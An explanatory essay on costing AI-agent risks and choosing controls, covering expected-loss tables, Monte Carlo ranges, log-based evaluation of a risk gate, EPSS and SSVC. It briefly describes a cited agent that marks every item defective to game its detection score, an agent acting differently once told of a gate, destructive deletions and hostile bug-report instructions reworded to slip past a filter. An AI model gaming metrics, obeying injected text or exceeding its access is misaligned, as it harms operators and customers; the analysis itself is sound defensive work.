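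Finally, the team asks why each of these might happen. The agent might delete a live table because it has mistaken the live database for a test copy, because a bug report contains an attacker's instruction, or because a freeze on changes is stated in its prompt but not enforced. A filter for hostile text would help only in the second case, while an access key without permission to delete tables would prevent the deletion in all three.

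A language model can suggest further scenarios, as in the study by La Malfa and colleagues. They describe a quality-control agent that halts production by marking every item as defective to maximise its detection score. The team still has to estimate how often each scenario would happen.

### Which control to buy first

Suppose the shop's team settles on three scenarios and makes these estimates:

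| Scenario | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 0.10 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Leaked secret, such as a password | 0.30 | $60,000 | $18,000 |
| Runaway spending | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

It then considers three controls:

| Control | Yearly cost | What it prevents | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials with backups | $12,000 | 75% of losses from destructive commands and 40% from leaks | $37,200 | $3.10 |
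| Input filter | $15,000 | 50% of losses from leaks | $9,000 | $0.60 |
| Spending cap | $1,000 | 90% of losses from runaway spending | $9,000 | $9.00 |

The restricted credentials and the spending cap are worth buying, but the filter costs $6,000 more than it saves. The cap saves as much as the filter for a fifteenth of the price. The shop should therefore pay to prevent runaway spending before it pays to prevent leaked secrets, even though leaked secrets cause larger losses.

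If the team instead addressed the risks in the order listed, it would buy the credentials and then the filter, which together cost $27,000. The credentials would already have reduced the expected loss from leaks to $10,800. If the filter halved that, it would save only another $5,400, for a total of $42,600. The credentials and the cap together would save more, $46,200, and cost only $13,000.

Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that when controls have uncertain but correlated effects, funding them from the top of a priority list can fail to select the best set.

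A list can lead to poor choices even when the controls don't interact. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared several ways of spending a fixed budget on simulated risks. Simple formulas based on the size of each risk sometimes achieved only 60 per cent of the best possible risk reduction. Choosing by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except with the smallest budgets.

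That exception would apply if the shop had exactly $12,000. If it chose controls by saving per dollar, it would buy the cap first and could no longer afford the credentials, so it would save $9,000 instead of $37,200. Three controls allow only eight combinations, so the team can compare them all.

### Replacing single values with ranges

Estimates such as 0.10 destructive commands a year are uncertain, so the team should give each one as a range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The table uses each earlier estimate as the median of its range, meaning the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower.

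| Scenario | Times a year | Cost each time | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | 0.02 to 0.5 | $80,000 to $2 million | $104,000 |
| Leaked secret | 0.1 to 0.9 | $12,000 to $300,000 | $36,000 |
| Runaway spending | 1 to 4 | $1,000 to $25,000 | $18,000 |

The estimated average loss from destructive commands is now $104,000, compared with $40,000 before. The earlier estimate multiplied two middle values, which understated the loss. The high end of the cost range is $1.6 million above the middle value and the low end is only $320,000 below it, so the average cost is higher than the middle value. The exact averages depend on the shape of the curve, assumed here to be lognormal, which means a value is as likely to be more than five times the middle as less than a fifth of it.

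A Monte Carlo simulation shows how much the total could vary from year to year:

1. Draw a yearly rate for each scenario from its range.
2. Draw the number of events in that year, given the rate.
3. Draw a cost for each event.
4. Add up the costs with and without each control.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an established cybersecurity method, works similarly. It breaks risk into factors, simulates them and gives the result in money, so that managers can treat the risk like other business risks (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025).

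Given the ranges in the table, about 86 years in 100 would have no destructive commands, and about 3 in 100 would have more than $1 million in losses from such commands.

With these ranges, the filter by itself would now save about $18,000 a year, more than its $15,000 cost. But if the shop already had restricted credentials, the filter would save only about $11,000. It would then be worth adding only if there were more than about 0.52 leaks a year, which has about a one in five chance under the team's range. The team should therefore try to find out how often secrets leak. It doesn't need a better estimate of runaway spending, because the cap would be worth buying even with one average-sized incident a year. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, state the general rule that information has no value if it can't change a decision.

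### Measuring a control's effect from logs

The percentages for each control may be the least certain numbers in the example. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed how a company can estimate some of them from its logs before it changes an agent. In the paper's main case, a second model scores the risk of each action, and a gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. The analyst uses logs from before the company installed the gate to work out what the gate would have done in each run.

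Suppose the four actions in a run had risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 would stop the run at the third action, which would prevent harm caused by the fourth action but not harm caused by the second. An analyst can't tell these cases apart if the log records only that the run was harmful. In a test on 300 runs, analysts could use logs of when harm occurred to establish that at most 6.4 per cent of runs would be harmful with the gate. Without the timing, the limit was 15.9 per cent.

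Some gates refuse an action but let the agent try something else, and the old logs can't show what it would try. Zhao and colleagues had saved copies of the agent's working environment before risky actions, so they restored these copies and ran only the part of each run that followed a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful runs for two such gates, based on a log of 7,200 runs.

| | Possible range from the log alone | Forecast after the reruns | Result in live runs |
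|---|---|---|---|
| Looser gate | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Stricter gate | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Zhao and colleagues finalised the forecasts before reading the live results. About 34 per cent of the logged runs were harmful without a gate, so the stricter gate roughly halved the harm. The shop needs this kind of percentage for its table of controls.

They had also decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show that at most 25 per cent of runs were harmful and at least 37 per cent succeeded. The forecasts and the live runs both led them to approve the stricter gate and reject the looser one. A simpler method, which treats every refusal as the end of the run, would have led them to approve the looser gate by mistake. The reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions.

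The method's main tests took place in a sandbox and counted violations of a written policy, so a company would still have to estimate the harm in money. Live results were slightly worse than forecast each time. When the researchers told the agent about a gate, it behaved differently, and more runs ended early than predicted from the logs. Old logs also didn't help predict the effects of a new model, which reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

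### EPSS: forecasts tested on later events

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), used in software security, is a good example of a frequency forecast that people regularly test. It estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It updates daily, using information such as the vulnerability's age, its vendor, online discussion and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes how EPSS's developers built the third version from 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts.

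Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* evaluates a rule for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by three measures. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects. Coverage (recall) is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects, and efficiency (precision) is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
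|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Use EPSS, with a cut-off that gives similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The fifth version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast 1.

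An outside test of the fourth version had more mixed results. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each vulnerability's scores as they stood 30 days after its publication, selected the top 5 per cent by EPSS and by CVSS, and counted how many entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days.

| Vulnerabilities published | Later entered the catalogue | Selected by EPSS | Selected by CVSS | Expected from random selection |
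|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | About 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025. CVSS gave so many vulnerabilities the same score of 9.8 that publication date decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places on its list. Even the best possible tie-breaking would have found only 9 of the 40. In early 2026, CVSS could have found from 1 to 5 of the 11, depending on how ties were broken, so that period doesn't show which system is better. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

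*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical. It found that fewer than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS probability above 50 per cent before they were listed, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. But low probabilities can be accurate, as they would be if attackers exploited ten of 100 vulnerabilities that each had a forecast of 10 per cent. In the 2025 test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, only 0.8 per cent of EPSS's selections later entered the catalogue, but that was eight times the rate for all the vulnerabilities.

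An EPSS probability also covers attacks on any organisation, so the probability for a particular company is lower. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of known exploited vulnerabilities are used against at most 0.02 per cent of organisations. If such a vulnerability has an EPSS probability of 50 per cent, an average organisation's chance of being attacked through it is about 1 in 10,000.

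The shop can use EPSS to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit known vulnerabilities in the software around its agent. EPSS only covers vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, so it can't forecast a valid but destructive command. Nobody has millions of recorded agent failures to build an equivalent from. The shop can still make dated forecasts and check them, as EPSS does. For example, each month it could forecast how many of the agent's actions its controls will block, then compare the forecast with the logs.

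### SSVC: decisions without scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method from the critics of CVSS, avoids numbers. Spring and colleagues argue that numbers are more useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management met neither condition.

In the version that CISA (2022) published for US public bodies and critical infrastructure, an analyst answers four questions about a vulnerability:

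- Are attackers exploiting it, has someone published a way to exploit it, or neither?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker get partial or total control of the affected software?
- Is the possible effect on essential work and public well-being low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means repairing it sooner, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible.

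Suppose the shop's agent depends on a program with a flaw that gives attackers total control, and the possible effect is medium. If someone has published an attack that can't be automated, the outcome is Track*. If attackers start using it, the outcome becomes Attend, and if they also learn to automate it, the outcome becomes Act.

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that maintains SSVC, suggests listing each combination on its own row in a text file, so that team members who disagree about how much risk to accept can discuss the specific row. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need testing. CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, so an analyst with no information has to choose the most reasonable assumption.

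SSVC helps a company decide how urgently to repair a known flaw, but not whether to add a filter or a spending cap. Analysts following CISA's guide record how difficult a repair would be, but the difficulty doesn't affect its priority.

A company could write a similar tree for an agent's actions. It might block irreversible deletions of live data, require approval if a backup exists, and allow deletions in a test copy. This would cover the main danger in the Replit case without the company having to estimate how often it occurs.

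### Models of AI misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models AI-assisted crime by first estimating each risk with little or no use of AI, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review. It represents this baseline as a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each step depends on earlier ones.

The researchers then estimated how the steps would change as AI became more capable. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in a Delphi study, and language models produced others. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results into a range for the total risk.

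One specialist reviewed each baseline, and one expert looked for implausible values among all the language models' estimates. Such reviews can catch obvious mistakes, but a single reviewer can't show how much experts disagree. The tests of EPSS and *AGENT-RISK* compared forecasts with later events, which is a stronger check. Researchers could test part of these models this way, by predicting next year's number of attacks and typical loss.

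Before the shop upgrades its agent's model, it could record how often the current agent causes each kind of problem, use those rates as a baseline, and estimate how the new model would change each one. Asking only whether the new model is "riskier" would combine these changes into one judgment.

### Are the numbers invented?

The shop's figures are guesses, and a simulation can make them look more scientific than they are. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

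One reply is that a risk matrix needs guesses too. Wall points out that a company would consult some or all of the same experts for either a matrix or a simulation. They have to judge the overall likelihood and impact directly for a matrix, whereas a simulation lets them help build a model from parts they understand better, and others can question each part.

The company can also ask how high an estimate would have to be to change its decision. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies this break-even method to the increase in US domestic security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It calculates that the increase would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to be worthwhile. A reader can judge whether that is realistic without knowing the exact probability of an attack.

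For the shop, restricted credentials with backups cost $12,000 and prevent 75 per cent of the $400,000 loss from a destructive command. Even if they had no effect on leaks, they would be worth buying if destructive commands happened more than once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. The team can agree that the true rate is above 0.04 without agreeing that it is 0.10.

A clean record may be too short to show that an event is rare. When an event hasn't happened in n trials, statisticians often use 3/n as a rough 95 per cent upper limit on its rate. If a company ran 20 similar agents for a year without a destructive command, the limit would be 0.15 a year for each agent. The company would need 75 agent-years without one to bring the limit down to 0.04.

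If the decision changes within the plausible range, as it does for the filter, the team should say so and either collect more evidence or choose the option that is easier to reverse.

### Attackers who adapt

Probabilities are harder to interpret when an attacker can respond to them. Many security assessments multiply the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting damage (consequence). Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula leaves out correlations between these factors and can't show how best to divide a budget among defences.

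Suppose the shop's input filter fails on 10 per cent of days, and an attacker sends hostile bug reports on 10 per cent of days. Multiplying the two gives a successful attack on 1 per cent of days. But if the attacker can tell when the filter is down and attacks only then, attacks succeed on 10 per cent of days.

Brown and Cox show how this can lead to a bad decision. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either could kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender might protect only against B.

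But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much in advance, protecting only against B is still the right choice.

Brown and Cox were responding to Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what attackers may learn should consider a set of plausible probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the shop, this strengthens the case for restricted credentials over the filter. Attackers can keep rewording an instruction until it passes the filter, which might reduce the filter's effect from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, but rewording won't give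 the agent access to data that its key doesn't permit.

In this example, the objection applies mainly to leaked secrets. Runaway spending and most destructive commands need no attacker, so past frequencies predict them better, as long as the agent and its work stay much the same. The team should revisit its estimates for attacks whenever attackers change their methods.

### Rare catastrophes

Expected loss doesn't distinguish a smaller, more frequent loss from a rare disaster. A 10 per cent yearly chance of losing $400,000 and a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $40,000 a year. A large company may regard them as equal, but the $10 million loss would bankrupt a small one.

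Wall argues that a risk assessment has to include what could happen, how likely it is, how large the loss would be and how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes. A simple way to account for those feelings is to limit the chance of a large loss, as well as comparing average losses. The shop might require that the yearly chance of losing more than $1 million to destructive commands stay below 0.5 per cent.

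Based on the shop's ranges, the chance of losing more than $1 million is about 3 per cent without any controls. Restricting the agent's credentials makes destructive commands rarer, while backups reduce the loss from each one. If the 75 per cent saving came entirely from fewer destructive commands, the chance would fall to about 0.7 per cent. If it came entirely from smaller losses per command, the chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The average saving is the same in both cases, but only the backups would meet the shop's limit.

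These figures depend on the extreme ends of the ranges, where the team has the least evidence. A simulation also leaves out any disaster that the hazard analysis missed. If a loss would be irreversible or fall on people who never accepted the risk, the company should limit what the agent can do, even if the average loss looks small. The estimates should include customers' losses, even those the company would not have to pay for.

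### When a checklist is better

A checklist is better when a control costs less than the analysis. For example, a $1,000 spending cap doesn't justify a week spent estimating losses from runaway spending. A checklist is also better when a law or contract requires the control anyway, when a team has to act within hours, or when experts can't give a range narrow enough to affect the decision.

Checklists also work well for many similar agents. A company with 200 coding agents could carry out one detailed analysis and turn the results into a short list for each team:

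- The agent's key can't delete live data.
- Someone has restored a backup successfully in the past month.
- The cloud account has a spending limit.
- Test and live systems use different passwords.

The company should repeat the analysis when the agents get a new model, a new tool or wider permissions. A team whose agent differs from the others, for example because it can send payments, needs its own estimate.
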